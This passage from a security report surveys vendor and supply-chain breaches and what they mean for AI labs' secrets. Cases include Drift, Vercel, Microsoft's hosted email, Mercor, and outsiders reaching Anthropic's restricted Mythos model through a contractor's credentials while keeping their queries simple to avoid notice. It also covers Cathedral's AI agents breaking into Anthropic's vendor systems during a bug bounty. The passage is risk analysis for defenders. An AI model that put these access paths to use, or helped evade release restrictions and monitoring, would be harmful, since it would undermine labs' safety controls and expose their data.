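Google tracks the intruder as UNC6395 and has not publicly identified the group. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) instead attributes the Drift theft, and similar thefts through two other connected apps, Gainsight and Klue, to the criminal group ShinyHunters. Google's label is safer to use because the SC Media article is a short summary of another outlet's story.

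*Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) describes another breach by the same method, in which an intruder in Klue's systems reached its customers' data in Salesforce and other sales tools. Klue noticed the intrusion on June 12, 2026. The affected customers included the security companies Huntress and Tanium, whose own defenses did little to protect this data once Klue had lost control of its connections to those tools.

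### Vercel and Context.ai

Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, suffered a breach in 2026 through Context.ai, a company it had never hired. Context.ai offered an office suite whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications. A Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel's own settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access to the company's Google Workspace.

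Trend Micro dates the start of the attack to about February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected Context.ai. In March Context.ai discovered an intruder on its Amazon servers, hired investigators, told one customer and closed the product. It did not realize until April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' access tokens, which closing a server does not cancel.

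According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into the company's internal systems. There the attacker decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that a hosted program reads when it starts. They often include passwords and keys for other services. Vercel did not list variables that customers had marked as sensitive among those exposed.

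Vercel disclosed the breach on April 19, found a small number of additional victims over the following days, and closed the incident on October 16. It has not named the attacker but calls them "highly sophisticated", citing their speed and their knowledge of its product. The later steps may have been sophisticated, but getting in required only an infected computer at a small supplier and one employee's click on a permission screen.

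The permissions explain much of the difference between this case and the theft of Drift's email tokens, which exposed a few mailboxes. Here, one token with broad permissions led to a whole company's systems and then to its customers' secrets. A list of Vercel's approved vendors would not have included Context.ai.

### Disney's Slack archive

In 2024, a hacker stole Disney's Slack messages by using an employee's login rather than breaching Slack itself. According to the US Justice Department, Ryan Kramer, a 25-year-old Californian, posted a program online early that year that supposedly made AI art but gave him access to the computer of anyone who installed it. A Disney employee installed it on a personal computer, where Kramer found the employee's stored passwords. In May he used them to log in to Disney's Slack workspace and downloaded about 1.1 terabytes from thousands of channels.

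In July Kramer contacted the employee, posing as a member of a Russian activist group, and threatened to release the data. The employee did not respond, and Kramer published it. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 44 million messages in the archive. Disney told its staff in September 2024 that it would stop using Slack, and Kramer agreed in 2025 to plead guilty.

This theft falls on the customer's side of the five access paths, and it is the closest case to RAND's hypothetical training recipe in a busy channel. One employee could read thousands of channels, so Kramer did not need an administrator's account or a bulk export. Anthropic accepts the same kind of exposure with its open channels, although a lab may be much better than Disney was at noticing an account that suddenly downloads a terabyte.

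Disney learned of the download about two months later, and only because Kramer wanted attention. A thief who wanted the contents for himself could have kept quiet.

### Vendors lose their own code

Vendors rely on other vendors too. At the end of December 2022, Slack reported that someone had stolen a few employees' access tokens and used them to enter its GitHub account. The intruder downloaded private code on December 27, and Slack learned of the suspicious activity two days later. It said the code included neither its main product nor any customer data, and did not name a culprit.

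GitHub itself lost far more in May 2026, when an intruder copied about 3,800 of its internal repositories before GitHub detected the access on May 18. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) attributes the breach to a malicious version of an extension for a popular code editor, which compromised one employee's computer. Sophos identifies the intruder as a group that calls itself TeamPCP and reportedly offered the code for sale at $50,000 or more. GitHub said the breach did not affect customers' data or the code they store on its platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *GitHub confirms breach of 3,800 internal repos* (2026).

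Neither theft is known to have exposed a customer's workspace. They still matter to customers because an intruder can use a vendor's code account to get further into its systems, as the Salesloft case showed. It happened again in November 2026 at 1Password, a password manager company. An attacker used an employee's GitHub account to read the company's source code and push malicious code to its servers, which then downloaded customers' names, email addresses and other administrative data (1Password, 2026).

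The attacker did not get the stored passwords. 1Password does not hold the keys that decrypt them, so even malicious code on its servers could not send them out in readable form. Chat and document vendors mostly do not use this kind of end-to-end encryption, so a similar intrusion at one of them could expose users' messages.

### State intrusions into Microsoft's hosted email

States broke into email on Microsoft's cloud twice in 2023 and 2024. The victims of the earlier intrusion had made no mistake that let the attackers in. Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, accepts a login token if it carries a valid Microsoft signature. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which US investigators linked to China, had obtained one of the keys that make these signatures, so it could produce tokens for other people's mailboxes without stealing passwords. Microsoft had created the key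 in 2016 for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in its software, tokens signed with the key also worked for business and government mailboxes.

The group began reading mail in May 2023. It reached 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed the intrusion in mid-June, about a month after it began, because its security staff had written a rule that checked a detailed log of who opened which messages. The department then alerted Microsoft. At the time, Microsoft sold that log only with a more expensive license, so customers on cheaper plans could not have run the same check.

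The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, concluded in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage and had not yet automated the job. Other large cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft also left its probable explanation of the key's theft on its website for months after learning that it had no supporting evidence. When the board reported, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

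This is the most worrying documented case for a lab, because a state could open any mailbox it chose hosted by one of the world's largest vendors, and a customer's passwords, staff training and two-factor authentication would not have stopped it. The board had access to Microsoft's staff and documents, so its account deserves more weight than a victim's own notice. Few later breaches will get such scrutiny, because the US government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

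The second intrusion, which began in late November 2023, hit Microsoft's own staff. A group working for Russia's foreign intelligence service guessed the password of an old test account that had no two-factor authentication. The group used that account to take control of an old connected app with broad permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems, then created more apps and gave them access to employees' mailboxes. It read mail belonging to senior leaders and to security and legal staff until Microsoft noticed on January 12, 2024.

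Microsoft found that the group had first looked for information about itself, which is close to what an intruder would want from a lab's incident plans. In March 2024 Microsoft added that the group was using passwords and keys from the stolen email to get into more systems, and had reached some of its source code. Customers had emailed some of those passwords and keys to Microsoft. The US cybersecurity agency then ordered federal agencies to check their correspondence with Microsoft and replace any exposed credentials.

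### ConnectWise and the Microsoft 365 campaign of 2026

In the fall of 2026, attackers stole and abused credentials held by Cloud Backup, a product of ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. Cloud Backup connects to customers' Microsoft 365 workspaces, which include email, documents and chat, so its credentials can be used to sign in to many customers' workspaces. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the theft and abuse to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state.

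The group automated the work with ARTEX, an AI agent framework for penetration testing. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, gives Microsoft's figures of more than 2,250 targeted workspaces and 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. These figures do not show how many workspaces the group entered.

Most of the attempts failed, but the group gained privileged and lasting access at many organizations, in several cases in less than three hours (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). The campaign had been running since September, and Microsoft described it publicly on October 21. Its victims included government, defense and technology organizations. Once inside, the group collected credentials and tried to expand its permissions to gather more data.

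EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026) reports that in some workspaces the intruders changed applications' credentials. An intruder who adds a credential may still have access after the customer disconnects ConnectWise. A lab that removes the app after such a breach would therefore also have to look for anything else the intruder set up.

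### Notion's AI chats

Notion, a document service that OpenAI's staff use for some of their records, had a smaller breach that autumn. The breach is more directly relevant to research text than most of the others. Notion had hired Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, to classify customers' conversations with Notion's AI assistant. Fireworks rented development machines from a cloud provider. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that an attacker broke into the provider on October 23, 2026 and reached Fireworks' machines a day later. Fireworks linked the attack to a group that resells stolen access to language models.

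Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep Notion's data but kept some anyway, and Notion learned this only during its investigation. A customer could not have learned from Notion's terms that the transcripts existed, or that someone who had broken into a company two suppliers away could reach them.

On November 6, 13 days after intruders reached its machines, Fireworks told Notion that they might have had access to customer data. Notion told its customers that under 1 percent of workspaces were affected and stressed that the transcripts had no labels showing who wrote them or which company they came from. The lack of labels protects privacy better than it protects ideas. If a researcher had asked the assistant to tidy up a description of a training method, the method would be just as useful to a rival without her name. No public evidence shows that any AI lab's conversations were exposed.

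According to *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026), Notion had reported by November 17 that the breach also exposed third-party API keys, which are credentials that one program uses to call another. Notion's first notice had said that the breach affected no other data from customers' workspaces.

### Delays, credentials and growing estimates

The cases differ in who attacked and how quickly anyone found out:

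| Case | Access path | Time before discovery | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack's code, 2022 | Customer's side (Slack as GitHub's customer) | 2 days | Unknown |
| Government email at Microsoft, 2023 | Breach of the vendor | About a month | Group linked to China |
| Microsoft's staff email, 2023–24 | Customer's side, then a connected app | 6 to 7 weeks | Russian foreign intelligence |
| Disney's Slack archive, 2024 | Customer's side | About 2 months | One man in California |
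| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Breach of the app's maker, then its tokens | 12 days from the first query, 5 months from first entry | UNC6395 |
| Vercel, 2026 | Connected app | About 2 months | Unknown |
| ConnectWise customers, 2026 | Connected app | Under 2 months, counting from September | Group aligned with China |
| Notion's AI chats, 2026 | Breach of a subcontractor | 13 days | Group that resells access to AI models |

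Most of the intruders had access for between two weeks and two months, long enough to copy a workspace many times over, since software can fetch thousands of tickets in one request. Faster detection would have done more to limit the intruders' later actions than to reduce the initial theft. It would have helped Context.ai's users, because their tokens were useful to an intruder only until somebody cancelled them.

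The intruders repeatedly looked for more credentials, whether in support tickets, staff email or a hosting company's settings. A key in an old message can open a system that the original token could not reach. An AI lab's workspace may therefore be worth stealing even if it contains no research, because a key pasted into an incident channel might give access to the servers where research is stored.

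The criminals in these cases showed little interest in research ideas. UNC6395 wanted passwords, Kramer wanted attention, and the group behind the Fireworks attack resells access to language models. Such a group might not recognize a training recipe in the data it stole, but it could sell the whole archive to somebody who would. The reported asking price for GitHub's code is well within the budget of an industrial spy on RAND's scale.

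First estimates of the damage tended to be too low. Google, Vercel and Notion all widened theirs within days, and Context.ai took about a month to recognize that its users' tokens had been stolen. A lab should probably not assume it is safe just because a vendor's first notice indicates that it was unaffected.

### Third parties in Verizon's count

The best-known count of breaches comes from the telecommunications company Verizon, which collects anonymous cases from nearly a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers incidents from November 2024 through October 2025, so it could include the Drift theft but none of the 2026 cases above.

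Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that a third party played a role in 48 percent of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. The share was 30 percent a year earlier and, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), 15 percent the year before that, so it has more than tripled in two years.

The category is much wider than workplace software. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) explains that Verizon includes vendors that supply the victim's software, host its data, or have a connection into its systems. Slack hosts data, and Drift had a connection into its customers' systems. Since 2024, Verizon has also included cases in which attackers exploit a flaw in a product that the victim runs on its own machines, so a company that kept all its data in its own building could still appear in the 48 percent.

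Such flaws may account for part of the increase. Software vulnerabilities are now attackers' most common way in, used in 31 percent of breaches, while abuse of stolen credentials has fallen to 13 percent. Verizon also examined roughly 12,000 confirmed breaches for the 2025 edition and nearly twice as many for 2026, and a different mix of contributors could change the share even if attackers behaved as before.

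A single campaign can also visibly affect the count. If contributors had reported each of the 700 or so organizations in the Drift case as a separate breach, that theft alone would make up about 3 percent of the total. An increase is believable, given how many services a typical company now connects to each other, but its exact size is less certain.

The figure is a share of the breaches that happened, not a company's chance of suffering a vendor breach. It would rise if companies got better at stopping all other kinds of breach. It varies by industry, from 32 percent in healthcare to 61 percent in manufacturing. Verizon's summary has no separate figure for AI developers.

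Black Kite, a company that rates vendors' security, counts vendors' incidents instead of victims' breaches. BriefGlance's *Third-Party Breach Report Reveals Growing Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* gives Black Kite's count for 2025 as 136 major incidents affecting 719 named companies, an average of about 5.3 per incident. Black Kite estimates that another 26,000 unnamed companies were affected. Including them would raise the average to nearly 200, so any figure for how far a vendor breach spreads depends almost entirely on that estimate.

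The median vendor in Black Kite's data took 10 days to detect an intrusion, and the median disclosure delay was 73 days. If a lab's vendor took that long to disclose a breach, a rival could have had the lab's recent work for more than two months before the lab heard about it. Verizon and Black Kite both sell security services, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but the underlying cases are real.

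### The arithmetic of many vendors

None of these counts gives the yearly chance that a particular vendor will have a breach. An assumed figure can still show how the risk grows with the number of vendors. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of a breach in a given year and that the breaches are independent of each other. One vendor then gets through the year safely with probability 0.99, and *n* vendors all do so with probability 0.99^*n*. The chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99^*n*:

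- about 40 percent for 50 vendors
- about 95 percent for 300 vendors

The result depends heavily on the assumption. If each vendor's chance were 0.2 percent, the answers would be about 10 percent and 45 percent.

The number of vendors is also hard to know. Vercel's managers would not have counted Context.ai, and Notion's customers had no reason to count Fireworks or the cloud provider behind it. In Verizon's data, 67 percent of the people who used AI services on company devices did so through accounts their employer did not manage. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2 percent of the policy violations that Verizon's contributors recorded when staff sent data to unauthorized AI tools. The vendors of those tools are probably missing from the official list.

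Breaches are also correlated, because vendors rent servers from the same few companies, install the same open-source components and connect to each other's products. In the extreme case, 50 vendors all depend on one supplier, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that all of them are breached and a 99 percent chance that none are. The expected number of breaches a year is still 0.5, the same as if breaches were independent. Shared suppliers therefore make years with at least one breach rarer than the simple sum suggests, but make the bad years much worse.

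A criminal who finds one vendor well defended can move on to an easier victim. A state that wants a particular lab's secrets may instead try that lab's vendors one after another until it gets in. The lab's risk would then be higher than the average customer's, and a rate based on ordinary crime would understate it.

A breach at a vendor does not always expose a lab's secrets. Thieves took Slack's and GitHub's own code but, as far as anyone knows, did not open any customer's workspace. The Notion breach exposed transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces, and the 1Password breach exposed names and addresses. Most of a lab's vendors, such as its payroll company, hold none of its research.

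Suppose, using invented numbers, that five of the 50 vendors store research text, such as the researcher's idea in the earlier example, and that one in five breaches at these vendors exposes the lab's own workspace. The yearly chance of such an exposure is then about 1 percent, not 40. If 30 connected apps can also read the text, and each carries the same risk as a vendor, the chance rises to nearly 7 percent. In this example, the risk depends more on how many apps can read research text than on how many vendors the lab uses.

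### Thefts that enter no count

Verizon includes a case only if somebody has confirmed that an outsider obtained the data. This rule excludes rumors, but also thefts that nobody noticed. Ransomware attacks are harder to miss because the attackers have to contact the victim to demand money, and they are part of 48 percent of the breaches in the 2026 edition of its report.

Spies have no such reason to make contact, so the counts probably understate espionage more than any other motive. Detected espionage accounted for 2 or 3 percent of breaches in healthcare and finance, but 15 percent in manufacturing and 21 percent in education. Universities and manufacturers have research and designs that foreign governments want, and in that respect an AI lab is more like them than like a hospital.

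The Microsoft case illustrates how much can depend on luck. An intruder had access to email at more than 20 organizations, and the State Department raised the alarm because it had paid for better logs and written its own rule to search them. If it had bought a cheaper license, the intrusion might have lasted much longer.

Breach-notification laws in US states cover personal information, so a company that loses customers' addresses must usually tell them, but one that loses only a training method has no such duty under those laws. A vendor's contract may require it to inform the lab, but the lab need not tell the public. The public record is therefore more complete for thefts of personal data and credentials by people who wanted money or attention than for a state's covert copying of a lab's research.

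## Leaks of AI lab information through suppliers and shared tools

Public reports since 2023 describe six incidents in which a supplier or a shared tool exposed a frontier lab's information or let outsiders use one of its models. These incidents are more relevant to AI secrets than breaches at ordinary companies, but they are less well documented. Most of the accounts come from journalists, often citing anonymous sources, and the labs have confirmed only parts of them.

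### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its AI technologies from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times first reported the breach on July 4, 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI, according to Reuters' summary of the Times report (Reuters, 2024).

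OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the hack of the company's internal forum, informing staff at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. According to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) and other reports, they did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Verdict also reports that they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

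This is the only one of the six incidents in which the reports describe stolen research content. The Times's sources were anonymous, and "details about the design" could mean anything from a few remarks about a model's architecture to a complete training method. But the sources described staff discussing unreleased technology in writing, as the invented researcher in the earlier example did when she posted her idea.

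It is not publicly known how the hacker got in or what software the forum ran on. OpenAI had used Slack since 2018, so the forum may have been a Slack channel, but it could also have been a site that OpenAI ran itself. The theft shows that a lab's internal discussions are worth stealing, but it does not establish that an outside vendor was at fault.

### Files left open to anyone

A leak at Scale AI, which pays contractors to write and grade training data for AI developers, did not require an attacker. In June 2025, Business Insider reviewed dozens of Google Docs that Scale had used to manage projects for Meta, Google and xAI. Anybody with the link could open them. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reports that the documents included confidential training materials and private emails. Outsiders could also edit some of the files, so a malicious reader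 might have changed a client's project material as well as copied it.

Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from its systems, according to a statement reproduced by Watsoo, a site that repeats other outlets' reporting. Meta declined to comment, and Google and xAI did not immediately respond. The article mentions no evidence that the open files led to a breach. That is weak reassurance, because people can read documents shared this way without signing in, and Scale may be unable to find out who did.

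The reports also do not make clear whether the files contained an algorithmic secret. A guide for contractors on grading answers falls somewhere between a raw dataset, which RAND's definition excludes, and a training method, which it includes. Such a guide can reveal what a lab thinks its model does badly and what the lab counts as a good answer, but a rival would still need the data and the training method.

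Google's software worked as designed in this case. Scale chose the wrong sharing setting, and its clients could not have prevented the leak by changing their own settings.

Anthropic made a similar mistake with its own files. On March 26, 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog were in a data store that anyone could search. Anthropic closed the store to the public after Fortune alerted it. The company blamed "human error" in setting up its content management system, the software it uses to publish its website, and described the files as "early drafts of content considered for publication". Nolan (2026) reported that the files also included images, PDFs and details of an exclusive event for chief executives.

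One file was a draft blog post about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet announced. In it, the company wrote that it believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Anthropic then confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it was testing a new model with early customers and called it "a step change" in performance.

The draft was safety-relevant because it contained Anthropic's own judgment of an unreleased model's dangers. But Anthropic had written it for publication and announced the model, Mythos, the following month. The leak let competitors and hackers learn a few weeks early that the model existed. A list of unsolved flaws in the model's safeguards would have been far more damaging, but none of the files that Fortune described contained such a list or a training method.

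A few days later, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). This leak isn't one of the six, because it involved Anthropic's own product and Nolan does not attribute it to a supplier. Rivals may still have learned more from it than from the drafts, because a coding agent consists largely of the supporting software that RAND counts among algorithmic insights.

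### Mixpanel

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used the website where developers manage their access to its models. According to Apostol's *Mixpanel Breach Exposes Limited OpenAI API User Analytics Data*, attackers got into Mixpanel through a text-message phishing campaign. Techzine's *OpenAI sees API data breach via Mixpanel hack* reports that Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on November 9, 2025, and shared the stolen dataset with OpenAI on November 25. OpenAI published a notice the next day and stopped using Mixpanel.

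The attackers took names, email addresses and approximate locations. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI API Users Hit With Third-Party Security Breach* quotes a notice in which OpenAI said they had not obtained other data, including chats, requests to its models, passwords and access keys. This is plausible, because an analytics service does not need the text of conversations, let alone research documents.

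OpenAI's first notice described the affected people as users of its API, which lets developers' programs call its models. On December 19, OpenAI added a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help center tickets or logged in to the developer site. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), it had notified all of them in its original messages, so only the public description changed.

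### Mercor

A breach at Mercor in 2026 could have exposed much more than the one at Mixpanel. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A lab has to tell such a company what it wants its models to learn, which Mixpanel has no need to know.

The attack began with LiteLLM, an open-source library that developers use to connect their applications to AI services. TeamPCP, the group that later took GitHub's internal code, planted malicious code in the library to collect credentials. Developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, so the malicious code could spread widely even though it was removed within hours of its discovery. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

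Lapsus$, an extortion group, then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain Slack data, internal tickets and two videos of Mercor's AI systems talking with contractors. Nolan could not determine how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, and Mercor did not answer specific questions about the group's claims.

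The figure of four terabytes, which would be a very large theft, comes from extortionists, who profit from exaggeration. The size is also a poor guide to the contents. Nolan equates one terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video, so recorded interviews with contractors could fill most of the archive without including any research methods. A client's one-page project brief would take up almost no space and could be worth more than all the videos.

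Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed clients' datasets and information about their secret projects. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), citing WIRED, suggests that the hackers may have taken "blueprints" for how some leading models are built. Neither article identifies a method that was stolen.

After the breach, Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, two sources told WIRED. *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (WIRED, 2026) also reports that other large labs were reconsidering their work with Mercor, but does not name them. According to Benzinga, OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary datasets, and told reporters that its users' data was unaffected. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also investigated, and that the breach led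 to a class action affecting more than 40,000 people.

Meta's indefinite pause suggests that it took the possible exposure seriously, since stopping a supplier's work is costly. The pause isn't evidence that Meta found anything missing, because a cautious client would also stop sending material to a company that didn't yet know what it had lost.

If the samples are genuine, the thieves accessed Mercor's Slack messages and tickets. Even if a lab tightly restricts its internal channels, a contractor can discuss the lab's instructions in its own workspace, under rules the contractor sets.

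### From Mercor's data to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would release Claude Mythos only to a limited number of companies because of the model's hacking ability. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported the access on April 21, based on documents and one unnamed person, who also gave a live demonstration.

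One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group reportedly guessed Mythos's online location from the naming formats Anthropic had used for earlier models, which they knew from the Mercor breach. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes this step and traces the chain of events back to LiteLLM, whose security certificates are in dispute. The group asked the model only for simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention.

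Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond that vendor or affected its own systems. This is consistent with the reported role of the contractor but does not confirm the connection with Mercor. The contractor's credentials probably mattered more than the stolen details, since the group might have found the model by trial and error without them.

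If the account is right, though, a naming format helped outsiders get around a release decision Anthropic made for safety reasons. A naming format is neither an algorithmic secret nor a safety-relevant plan, and few companies would think to mark it confidential. A lab that checks a supplier's stolen files only for research methods could overlook details like this.

The group could use the model but did not get a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could in principle end the access by closing the contractor's account.

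### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was committed by an employee and did not involve an outside vendor. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's custom AI chips, networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another.

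A former Google engineer copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. According to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, prosecutors alleged that this got past the software Google used to detect confidential data leaving its network.

Google locked him out in late 2023, about a year and a half after he began copying documents, and only because it learned that he had presented his startup to investors in China. His lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google labeled confidential material incoherently (Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026)). They argued that documents so widely available were not legally trade secrets.

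In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but he let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

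On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Sources disagree on the size of an additional fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction. The US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

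The theft's harm to Google is hard to estimate. Prosecutors said the documents would have let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" and benefit from a decade of Google's work. Ding's lawyer said Ding had never used, transferred or sold them.

Ding was a deliberate insider, so his case falls outside the five access paths. It is useful here because Google runs its own document software, and keeping the files away from outside vendors did not stop him. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* described the theft shown by the trial evidence as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It still went undetected at Google until he advertised his startup, so a more careful thief would presumably have gone undetected for longer.

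### The incidents by access path

| Incident | Labs concerned | Access path | What got out | Research method exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | OpenAI | Unknown | Design details from staff discussions | Yes, according to anonymous sources |
| Scale AI's documents, 2025 | Meta, Google, xAI | Customer's side (Scale as Google's customer) | Training materials, private emails | Unknown |
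| Mixpanel, 2025 | OpenAI | Breach of the vendor | Names, email addresses, rough locations | No |
| Anthropic's drafts, 2026 | Anthropic | Customer's side | Close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a safety-relevant draft | None known |
| Mercor, 2026 | Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic | Breach of the vendor, through tampered software | Up to four terabytes, by the extortionists' claim | Unknown |
| Access to Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic | Misuse by a contractor's employee, reportedly helped by the Mercor breach | Use of a restricted model | None known |
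| *For comparison:* Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | Google | Deliberate insider | More than 2,000 pages on chips and training systems | Yes, trade secrets upheld by the judge |

Of the six incidents, one exposed research methods and one exposed only customer records. In two more, it is unknown whether the stolen or open files included a method. The other two were Anthropic's data store, which revealed a safety-relevant draft, and the Mythos incident, which let outsiders use a model without revealing how Anthropic had built it. The count excludes the startup Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems, which Cathedral's researchers presented as a test.

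In none of the six cases is an attacker known to have entered a lab's workspace by breaching Slack, Google Workspace or GitHub. No report mentions an access token stolen from a connected app either, although such tokens were central to several of the breaches at other companies. With only six cases, both absences could easily be due to chance.

Three of the six cases involved companies that help labs train or test models. These companies need to know something about a lab's research to do their jobs, and a young, fast-growing one is unlikely to have a security budget as large as Google's. So far, the public record gives labs more reason to worry about what they tell their data contractors than about Slack's own defenses.

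### Few known cases and the size of the risk

Only one theft of research methods has been reported in almost four years, which is some evidence that the risk is low. Journalists follow the leading labs closely, employees talk to them, and extortionists advertise what they have stolen. If criminals were regularly selling labs' training methods, some of those sales would probably have become public.

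However, labs do not have to disclose every loss, and whether they do can depend on the type of data. OpenAI published a notice about names and email addresses one day after Mixpanel sent it the stolen dataset. It did not announce the theft of design details from its forum, which became public about 15 months after the staff meeting because two people talked to a newspaper. Of the six incidents, only the Mixpanel breach exposed no research, and it seems to be the only one that became public through a lab's own announcement.

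Labs can also miss a theft, because copying a document leaves the original in place. Google still had every page that Ding took.

A hypothetical example shows how much the chance of disclosure matters. Suppose that thieves had copied research from labs ten times, and that each theft had a 10 percent chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that the public would hear of at most one theft is then about 74 percent (0.9^10 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9), so a record with one known case would be little help in telling ten thefts from one. If each theft instead had a 50 percent chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing of at most one of the ten would be only about 1 percent, and the same record would be strong evidence against ten thefts.

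The higher figure may be more accurate for extortionists, but even 10 percent could be too high for spies. The public record is therefore fair evidence that criminals have not often put labs' research up for sale, but very weak evidence about espionage.

Six incidents is not a small number for so few companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and xAI were each involved in at least one. Most are not known to have done much damage, but they show that keeping information about each of the five private has at some point depended on another company's security or on someone choosing the right sharing setting.

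## Authorized tests and experiments

Breach records include only thefts that somebody noticed and made public. Tests avoid that problem because the people who break in also report what they reached. However, testers choose the target and conditions, and often have something to sell.

### Cathedral's test of Anthropic

In October 2026, AI agents from the security startup Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's internal systems through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. The Washington Post reported the test on October 26 after reviewing a draft of Cathedral's report. Most other accounts rely on the Post, so they add little confirmation.

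Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outside researchers to report weaknesses in the company's systems. According to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into the lab's own software and failed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* that Cathedral then turned to commercial products that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. Cathedral said its agents needed less than 12 hours to find paths to sensitive information.

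*OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* (Wright, 2026) reports that Logan Graham, who leads cybersecurity at Anthropic, replied on X that the hack had really taken "several days". Both figures could be right if Cathedral counted from when its agents turned to the outside software and Graham counted from the first failed attempt. Graham's figure is the fairer measure of how long this test took, but an attacker who has read about the test can go straight to the vendors and skip the days of failed attempts.

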